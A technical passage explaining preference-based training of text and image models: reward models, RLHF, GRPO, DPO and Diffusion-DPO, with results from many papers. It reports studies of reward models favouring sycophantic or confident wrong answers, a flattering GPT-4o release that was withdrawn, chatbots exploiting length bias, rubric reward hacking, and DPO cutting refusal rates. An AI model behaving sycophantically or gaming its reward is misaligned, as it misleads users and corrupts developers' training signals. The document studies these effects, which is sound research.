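A scoring model can also be built from an image generator. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added a little noise to a finished picture and passed it, with its prompt, through Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. A small second network turned the generator's internal numbers into a score. Trained on the same data as HPSv3, this model reached 77.6% accuracy on HPDv3, so the choice of starting network made little difference on that test.

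### Picking the best of several outputs

The simplest use of a score is *best-of-n*. The generator produces n outputs for the same request, and the software keeps the one with the highest score:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y_1, \dots, y_n} r(x, y_i)$$

This leaves the generator's weights unchanged, and the user doesn't have to look through the candidates, but it requires n times as much generation. Suppose one in twenty of a chatbot's answers about bread is two sentences long. A batch of 16 then contains at least one short answer with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%, and a batch of 50 with probability 92%. The user sees a short answer only if it gets the highest score, so if the reward model learned from raters who like long answers, the software will discard it.

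*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-n with the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell on GenEval, which checks whether a picture has the right objects, colours, numbers and positions. The last row shows the paper's own reward model, trained on additional pairs of an unusual kind.

| Reward model | Correct, best of 4 | Correct, best of 16 | Correct, best of 50 |
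|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (2023) | 70.1% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 71.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |
| Su and colleagues' model (2026) | 71.8% | 75.2% | 78.1% |

With PickScore, making 50 pictures instead of 4 added only 1.5 percentage points. Extra pictures help only if the score can tell correct ones from incorrect ones.

### What the formula assumes

The Bradley-Terry model puts every output on one scale and assumes that everyone shares the same scores and chooses consistently. Consistency is a strict requirement because the preference rates for A over B and B over C determine the rate for A over C. If the first two rates are both 73%, the scores differ by 1 within each pair and by 2 between A and C, so the model predicts that people prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the real figure is 75%, no scores fit all three rates.

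The problem is worse when preferences form a cycle. Suppose three raters rank three recital posters:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each rater is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three B to C, and two out of three C to A. No three scores fit these majorities, just as no U fits one person's cyclic tastes. The model's best fit gives all three posters the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if the raters had no preferences.

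According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), one person's preferences can form a cycle when different attributes decide different comparisons. Someone might prefer image A to B for the pianist's hands, B to C for the lettering, and C to A for the colours.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores can represent majority preferences if and only if there is no such cycle. It also proves that, with at least three raters whose rankings follow a standard random model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of outputs grows. That result requires only one cycle among thousands of outputs, though, and the scores could still order nearly all the other pairs correctly.

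How often cycles occur in practice therefore matters more. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) looked for them in language models' comparisons of long answers. GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. AI judges like these now supply many of the labels, but the rate for people could be quite different.

Cycles can be represented by giving each output more than one number. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a model of this kind, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains why it works: it scores pairs, and swapping the two outputs reverses the sign of the score. In a simple version, each output is an arrow with coordinates (a₁, a₂), and the score of A against B is

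$$s(A, B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1$$

Three posters represented by arrows of length 1, pointing 120 degrees apart, form a cycle in which each beats the next by 0.87. The drawback of using arrows is that an output no longer has a score of its own. Best-of-n then needs a tournament, which has no winner among these three posters.

Putting everything on one scale causes a different problem, because how often people choose an answer is a poor guide to how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with removing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected answer in both cases, so Bradley-Terry treats the two improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only comparisons can always find the model a developer would like best. Improving some answers often makes others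 worse, and the labels don't record how much each change matters.

To remedy this, they asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took only about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. On new pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. This is partly expected, since only the first model had learned from amounts of money. The payments were also hypothetical, so the result doesn't show that the amounts measure importance correctly.

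The assumption of a single population fails whenever people's tastes differ. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that it is impossible to tell from pairwise choices alone which hidden groups of people made them.

### What text scores reward besides quality

A reward model can predict most of people's choices and still give high scores for the wrong reasons. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa. They mostly used questions with known answers, so they could tell when a higher score was a mistake.

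Researchers tested a reward model for *sycophancy*, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, using only questions on which the model already scored the correct answer highest. They then added the user's suggested answer to each question and checked how often the model scored that answer highest.

| Reward model | Agreement when the user is wrong | Agreement when the user is right |
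|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. Even the best model scored a wrong answer highest about a quarter of the time, on questions it had scored correctly before the user suggested anything.

The models also penalised answers that expressed doubt. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers, and accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the one stated with confidence, although the one that expressed doubt would serve a reader better.

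Some scoring models favour longer answers, while others favour shorter ones. The researchers used a language model to pad correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to about 477. The padding made the DeBERTa model more likely to score them above incorrect solutions. Several newer models instead scored short wrong solutions above long correct ones. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the old bias towards length, and apparently overcorrected. A score should not ignore length altogether, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that longer answers sometimes score higher because they are more informative.

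Two factors that have little to do with an answer's content also biased the scores: the order of multiple-choice options and the answer's resemblance to the style of particular language models. The correlation between style and score was weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for individual language models.

Fein and colleagues could reduce some of these biases without retraining. For length, they averaged the network's internal numbers h over long correct answers and over short ones, and took the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, as a direction p. They then removed that direction before computing the score:

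$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The method worked for length and doubt, and for option order in some of the models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder version of the standard test, stayed within a percentage point of the original 70.1%. Using the corrected scores to choose the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems raised the share of correct choices only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method failed for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right.

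Written principles do not necessarily solve this either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had the language model Gemma label preference pairs according to a constitution written for Anthropic's Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. It then fitted a reward model that adds up separate ratings for named qualities, and sycophancy still received a positive weight. Because the qualities have names, a developer can forbid a positive weight for sycophancy, which is much harder in a network with a single unexplained score. Biases are also linked, as *Reward Bias Substitution* stresses, so correcting one can strengthen another, especially once developers train a chatbot to maximise the score.

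Most of these tests concern facts, where a wrong score is easy to spot. For personal questions, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared reward models with the choices of the people who had asked them. Existing Skywork models predicted only 58.8% of clear preferences. People repeated their own choices 73.9% of the time, which would allow a model to reach about 85%. The Skywork models favoured answers that used the person's stored details much more often than the people themselves did. A model trained on such choices reached 72.8% for people it had not seen before. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the training data rather than from randomness in people's choices.

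### Beauty and accuracy in image scores

Image scores have a similar weakness. A good reward model for images should score a poster on both how attractive it is and whether it shows what the user asked for. To test the second ability alone, Su and colleagues gave a reward model one picture with two captions, such as "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid", and checked whether the correct caption got the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time.

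HPSv3's developers compared it with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision-language model they say they started from. To get a score from Qwen2.5-VL-7B without further training, they asked it whether the picture was a good image of the caption and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting people's choices (ImageRewardDB) | 56.6% | 66.8% |
| Same things, different arrangement (Winoground) | 83.4% | 66.9% |
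| Swapped attributes (SugarCrepe) | 95.7% | 72.1% |
| Positions of objects (WhatsUp) | 97.0% | 85.9% |
| Counting (CountBench) | 85.9% | 87.2% |

HPSv3 was 10.2 percentage points better at predicting choices than the model it was compared with, but 16.5 points worse on Winoground. This may not be an exact before-and-after comparison, because Ma and colleagues say they started from Qwen2-VL, an earlier version of that model. But Su and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a smaller model themselves, so preference training seems to cause the loss.

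The reason lies in how people usually compare images. Write the score of picture y for prompt x as r(x, y) = b(y) + m(x, y), where b is the picture's average score over all prompts, roughly its beauty, and m is how well it matches this prompt. For two pictures A and B made from one prompt, training sees only the total difference:

$$r(x, A) - r(x, B) = \big[b(A) - b(B)\big] + \big[m(x, A) - m(x, B)\big]$$

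Suppose people prefer poster A, which has better lighting and shows the pianist's hands on the keys. Training can lower the loss by raising b(A) without the network learning anything about hands. If lighting and sharpness predict most choices, training does little to preserve the finer abilities the network started with. Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help, because they contain the same shortcut.

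Su and colleagues therefore added pairs that share one picture but have different prompts, a correct one x₊ and an incorrect one x₋. They call these *CrossPairs*. The beauty term now cancels:

$$r(x_+, y) - r(x_-, y) = m(x_+, y) - m(x_-, y)$$

The only way to lower the loss is to score the correct prompt higher for this picture. The researchers needed no new human labels. They took existing datasets about the contents of pictures and changed a detail in each correct caption, for instance by swapping two colours, replacing "left" with "right" or changing a count by one. This gave 37,444 pairs, which they mixed with 119,765 ordinary ones from ImageRewardDB.

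| Test | Before preference training | Ordinary pairs only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting people's choices | 55.3% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Visual understanding, average | 85.4% | 78.4% | 85.3% |
| Winoground | 75.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |

The added pairs restored almost all of the lost visual understanding without making the model worse at predicting choices, although the Winoground score recovered only about half of its loss. The format of the data also mattered, since average visual understanding reached only 82.2% when the same sources were used as ordinary question-and-answer training.

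The cancellation removes shortcuts in the picture but not in the captions, so a network might still learn to recognise altered captions. The main tests also use altered captions, so they cannot rule this out. But Su and colleagues also used MJ-Bench, in which people judged which of two generated pictures better fits the same prompt. Both pictures have the same caption, so recognising altered captions does not help, and CrossPairs still raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0%. The gain may depend on the starting model, however. With SmolVLM2, another small vision-language model, ordinary preference training lowered visual understanding by 6.7 points, and CrossPairs recovered 4.2 of them.

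## Fine-tuning a text model on preferences

Best-of-n generates extra answers for every request. Developers can instead use preferences to change the model's weights, so that a single answer is likely to be good. The training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards each answer takes no more than before.

### Reward minus a penalty

If developers trained a chatbot only to raise its score, it would end up giving the highest-scoring answer every time, even where the reward model is wrong about it. They therefore subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the *reference model* π_ref, usually the chatbot as it was after fine-tuning on example answers. For a request x, training maximises

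$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first sum is the average score of the model's answers. The second is the *KL divergence*, written KL(π‖π_ref), which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number β sets how strongly differences from π_ref are penalized. It is unrelated to the β in Jeon and colleagues' choice formula, which described how reliably a person picks the best option.

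*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from settling on one kind of answer and keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

The best possible policy has a short formula. To find it, put both sums under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

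The denominators do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z(x), gives a proper policy:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*). Training cannot change the first term, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π\*.

For example, a chatbot might answer the question about bread with an essay 80% of the time and with two sentences 20% of the time. The reward model scores the essay 0 and the short answer 1. At β = 1, the essay's weight is 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 and the short answer's is 0.2 × e¹ = 0.54. The short answer's new probability is 0.54 / (0.8 + 0.54) = 0.40.

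| β | Probability of the short answer | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 1 in reward means that 73% of readers prefer the short answer. At β = 0.1 the chatbot gives the short answer practically every time, so the 27% who would rather have an essay almost never get one. The formula for the chatbot's answers also multiplies by π_ref, so an answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

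### One step of RLHF

Nobody can compute π\* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) instead moves the model towards π\* in many small steps.

In each step, the current model generates answers to a batch of requests and the reward model scores them. The software then works out each answer's *advantage*, meaning how much better it scored than expected. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, the model writes a group of N answers to the same request, and the group's average serves as the expected score. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write this as

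$$A(y_i) = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x, y_j)$$

Four answers about bread, with an average score of 0.4, might give these numbers:

| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct sentences | 1.2 | +0.8 |
| An essay | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Another essay | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| An essay with a mistake | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Finally, the software adjusts the weights to increase the sum of A(yᵢ) log π(yᵢ|x), which makes the short answer more likely and the other three less likely. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so every token in the short answer is weighted by the same advantage, even those in a clumsy phrase. The undeserved credit for such a phrase averages out only over many samples, as the phrase also appears in answers that score badly. If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the answers don't change the weights.

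One way to apply the KL penalty is to subtract β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from each answer's reward. The average of this quantity over the model's own answers is β times the KL divergence. At β = 0.1, an answer that is twice as likely under the trained model as under the reference model loses about 0.07 points.

Early RLHF used an older method, PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO trains an additional network to predict the score and measures the advantage against that prediction, whereas GRPO needs only the group's average, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains. Both methods can *clip* the update, so that once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, the objective does not increase if it changes further in the same direction. This limits how much one batch can change the model.

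### The experiments of 2020 and 2022

Stiennon and colleagues used RLHF to train models to summarise posts from the online forum Reddit. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on them, and fine-tuned language models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to those by the posts' authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate the authors' summaries. RLHF also made the summaries longer, which explains part of the benefit, about a third for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later reproduced the work with openly available models.

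In 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* extended the method from one task to many kinds of request. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The first stage fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, which saves effort because one ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Finally, PPO trained the fine-tuned model against a reward model learned from these rankings, using 31,000 prompts without human labels.

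Contractors preferred the largest resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

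The 85% figure overstates what preferences contributed, since GPT-3 had not learned from the example answers either. A fairer comparison is with the version that had learned only from those examples, which InstructGPT beat 73% of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of its own raters. RLHF made the model worse at some standard language tests, but mixing ordinary pretraining into the updates removed most of that decline.

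### Removing the reward model

RLHF requires a reward model and a constant supply of new answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can train on the preference pairs directly. They started from the formula for π\* and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

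This still contains Z(x), which nobody can compute. But Z(x) is the same for both answers in a preference pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels:

$$P(y_+ \succ y_-) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

The best policy therefore predicts people's choices without any mention of a reward. Developers can replace the unknown π\* with the model they are training, π, and adjust its weights until the predictions fit the data. The loss has the same form as the one for a reward model:

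$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses β log(π/π_ref) as an implicit score, which rises as an answer becomes more likely than it was in the reference model. As with a reward model, pairs that the scores put in the wrong order have the strongest effect on the model's weights. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting of pairs important because a simpler version without it could make the text degenerate.

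In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at summarising and at answering single questions. It also needed no text generation during training, which is why many developers with modest budgets adopted it.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap in log-likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers. Training can widen that gap by making the preferred answer more likely, but it can also make both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-likelihood falls further.

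Before training, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. Suppose training then lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 1 and that of the rejected answer by 3. At β = 0.1 the difference is 0.1 × (−1 + 3) = 0.2, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.2) = 0.60. By this measure the model has improved, yet the preferred answer is now only 37% as likely as before. With invented starting probabilities, the change looks like this:

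| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences (preferred) | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Essay (rejected) | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Everything else | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Nobody has compared the answers in the last row with anything, so they may be good short answers that are worded differently, or they may be nonsense.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect *likelihood displacement* and show that it can do serious harm. In their simplest test, a model reads a statement and replies with one word to show whether it agrees. They trained three small models with DPO on a single prompt and preference pair at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

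The explanation lies in how a language model chooses words. It stores a list of numbers for every token and compares it with its own internal numbers at that point in the text. The better the match, the more likely the token. Training on "No" over "Never" shifts the internal numbers in the direction W(No) − W(Never), where W stands for a token's stored list. Here is an invented case with two numbers per word, the first of which stands for agreement:

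| Word | Stored numbers W | Match with W(No) − W(Never) = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | 0 |
| Never | (−3, −1) | −5 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | 4 |

"Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so subtracting it pushes the model towards agreement. Training makes "No" more likely than "Never", as the loss requires, but it increases the probability of "Yes" the most.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how similarly the model represents the two answers. Let H₊ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the preferred answer, and H₋ the same sum for the rejected one. Their score is H₊·H₋ − ‖H₊‖², and a high value predicts a large fall in the preferred answer's probability. The number of characters that differ between the answers did not predict this fall.

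They then tried to make two chatbots refuse more unsafe requests. Each chatbot wrote two answers to every request, and a separate model labelled refusals as better. Because the chatbots already refused most of the time, both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, much like "No" and "Never". After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer also prevented it, but filtering the pairs raised refusals more.

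DPO still improves many chatbots' general answers, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often harmless there because many other answers are about as good. Displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews several studies in which DPO made models worse at maths and reasoning, and points out that only a few answers to such problems are correct.

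Once a preferred answer starts to lose probability, it rarely recovers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked preferred answers over four passes through the data. Of those that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three. A modified loss, which strengthens the pull towards the reference model for answers that have lost probability, cut this to 4.21%. The added term for the preferred answer also counters the decline, according to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), but the model still got worse at some tasks outside its training, so displacement is not the only problem with preference training.

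### Fixed pairs or fresh answers

Plain DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs. As the model changes, more and more of those pairs show answers it would no longer give, and none show its new mistakes. In *online* DPO, the current model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the next preference pair.

Lanchantin and colleagues compared these approaches using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained separate models for maths, where software checked the final answer, and for ordinary chat requests, where a reward model scored the answers. GPT-4 judged the chat answers against those of a standard competitor, with an adjustment for length.

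| Training | Maths problems solved (Math500) | Chat comparisons won (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, generating model updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, generating model updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Generating new answers during training mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. The answers did not have to come from the latest version of the model, so a slightly older copy can generate them in parallel while training continues. The chat results deserve some caution because answers grew longer during training as the model exploited the reward model's bias toward longer answers. Adjusting for length should remove much of that advantage, but no people judged the answers.

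It is not obvious why fresh answers help, since a reward model trained on the same pairs that DPO uses adds no information about what people want. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that under ideal conditions, with policies and reward models that can express the same preferences, training on fixed pairs and training online with a reward model lead to the same policy. But when they trained models to summarise, using the same pairs, starting model and DPO loss for both methods, online training clearly did better. Taking more training steps on the fixed pairs did not close the gap, and nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped.

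Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and online training then searches for text that satisfies it. DPO has to learn the harder skill, writing, directly from the preference pairs. In support, a reward model much smaller than the summariser chose the best of several summaries about as well as one the summariser's size. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single task, so it is unclear how far the explanation applies to tasks where judging is hard too.

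If people or another reliable judge can label the new answers, the benefit has a simpler explanation. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that each round of training then moves the model closer to the answers worth comparing, so the next round of labels is more informative. In their simplified setting, the number of labels needed to reduce the error to ε grows like log(1/ε) with fresh answers, but like 1/ε² in the worst case with answers from the original model alone. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by 100. The proof assumes a judge whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so these figures are not a forecast of savings in practice.

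The advantage also varies with the task and the size of the model. For *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) carried out about 240 training runs under matched conditions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 58.0% of school maths problems after training with a form of GRPO, against 49.1% after DPO with fixed pairs. Li attributes much of this difference to how well the models followed the required answer format. On harder competition problems, the five methods Li compared scored within about half a percentage point of one another. None of 20 versions of DPO was significantly better than the original, so developers probably gain more from better data than from a new loss function.

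Li did not run online training on the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters. *Aletheia* (2026) offers some evidence about the effect of model size from a different task, training models to judge computer code. GRPO's lead over DPO with fixed pairs shrank from 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 at 14 billion.

Even a fixed set of preference pairs works better when the model being trained wrote the answers. In *CroCo* (2026), the language model EuroLLM-9B improved in most tests after DPO on its own answers. After DPO on answers from another model, aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points and sometimes got slightly worse.

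### Combining preferences with checks and written principles

Preferences are now one training signal among several. For maths and programming, developers use *verifiable rewards*, which come from automatic checks such as comparing an answer with a known solution or running a unit test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The company first fine-tuned a model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then used reinforcement learning, combining signals for whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

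A weighted sum is the simplest way to write such a mixture:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x, y)$$

OpenAI does not publish the weights it gives to different training signals, though it says they shape the model's final behaviour. In April 2025 it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, which it had trained with an added signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says it starts from written principles and uses such ratings to teach models how to apply them (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

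*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's open model in far more detail. The developers fine-tuned the chat version on examples, then applied DPO, and finished with reinforcement learning. They found that DPO helped only when the two answers in a pair differed clearly in quality, which fits Razin and colleagues' warning about similar answers. They also limited how much longer the preferred answers could be. This lowered test scores right after DPO, but the model did better after reinforcement learning. A model's scores after DPO are therefore an unreliable guide to how good a starting point it is for reinforcement learning.

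Hardly any of Olmo 3's preference data came from people comparing answers. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 pairs treated a stronger model's answer as better than a weaker model's. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 more pairs covered longer conversations. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model agreed with users' mistaken views more than twice as often as before, and later training with verifiable rewards did not undo this. The pairs judged by GPT-4.1 contributed less to this increase than the pairs based on model strength.

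Written principles can be used to label training data. *From Constitutions to Control*, for example, used Claude's constitution to label preference pairs. This was a research experiment, so it does not show how Anthropic weighs the constitution against other signals.

General principles are often too vague to score an answer about bread. A *rubric* turns them into criteria for a particular request. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write the criteria from a good reference answer and sort them by importance. For the bread question, an essential criterion might be that the answer mentions changes in the starch, and an optional one that it is brief. A "pitfall" criterion might cover the common mistake of saying that bread goes stale only because it dries out. Another language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the software combines the results into a reward.

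Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to questions without a single correct answer, but the reward is only as good as the model that checks the criteria, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. Even in maths, where answers are easy to check, developers have to decide what else to reward. The paper cites 2026 reports from Microsoft AI and Xiaomi when discussing rewards for style, consistency and length. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that training teaches a model to satisfy the rubric, which may not mean giving the answer the rubric's writers intended.

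Lanchantin and colleagues tested what happens when one model learns from both automatic checks and a reward model. They used online DPO throughout, this time with GPT-4o judging the chat answers.

| Training | Maths problems solved (Math500) | Chat comparisons won (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Maths only | 58.7% | 36.2% |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 62.8% |
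| Maths first, then chat | 33.3% | 78.8% |
| Chat first, then maths | 54.7% | 71.9% |
| Both together | 57.3% | 65.6% |

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on chat preferences alone made it worse at maths than before, and doing so after maths training erased all the gains from that training. Training on chat first and then maths kept most of the maths improvement and still made the model better at chat than chat training alone did. Mixing chat and maths requests in every batch kept nearly all of the maths improvement but improved chat less. These results come from a single model, so the best order may differ for others.

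## Fine-tuning an image model on preferences

DPO compares the probabilities that a text model assigns to two answers. Such probabilities are hard to get from diffusion and flow models, because the same image could emerge from many different starting patterns of noise by many different routes, and its probability is the total over all of them. That total can't be computed in practice, so developers who want to train an image generator on preferences need a substitute for the probability or a method that does without it.

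### Denoising error instead of probability

A diffusion model tends to be better at removing noise from pictures that it is likely to generate. *Diffusion-DPO*, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, relies on this connection. Each generation step predicts the next canvas and adds a little random noise. The log-probability of a particular canvas falls with its squared distance from the prediction, so adding up the steps turns the log-probabilities in the DPO formula into squared errors.

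Let E(y) be the model's squared error when it removes noise from picture y, and E_ref(y) the reference model's error on the same noisy picture. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, write the loss in a compact form that also covers flow models:

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\big(\big[E(y_+) - E_{\text{ref}}(y_+)\big] - \big[E(y_-) - E_{\text{ref}}(y_-)\big]\big)\Big)$$

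In one training step, the software takes two posters made from the same caption and adds the same randomly chosen amount of noise to both. The current model and the reference model each try to remove the noise from each poster, which gives the four errors in the formula.

Suppose β is 50 and all four errors start at 0.10. Training then lowers the current model's error on the preferred poster to 0.09 and raises its error on the other to 0.12. The expression inside σ becomes −50 × (−0.01 − 0.02) = 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 0.82. The model now implies an 82% chance that people prefer the first poster, up from 50%, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20. In practice β is much larger. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 5,000, at which changes in error 100 times smaller would have the same effect.

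The substitution involves two approximations. The software adds noise to the finished picture because it can't recover the steps by which the model might have produced it. It also averages over noise levels outside the logarithm rather than inside it, which gives an upper bound on the intended loss.

As with text, only the gap matters. If the errors rose to 0.11 on the preferred poster and 0.14 on the other, the result would still be σ(1.5), even though the model had become worse at denoising both. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) uses a toy model to show how training can go wrong. The model generates dots in eight clusters, four of them labelled as good. Diffusion-DPO pulled the dots away from the ideal pattern, and after long training the model generated them in only a few places.

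The labels do make a difference on real pictures. Yuan and colleagues trained BrushNet, a model that fills in a missing part of a picture, on pairs labelled in different ways. GPT-4 gave the original model's results an average score of 79.4. The average was 79.2 after training on random labels and 82.7 after training on labels from the reward model PickScore. They also report that their final models, trained on the combined scores of several reward models, beat earlier models when people judged the results.

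### Reinforcement learning over denoising steps

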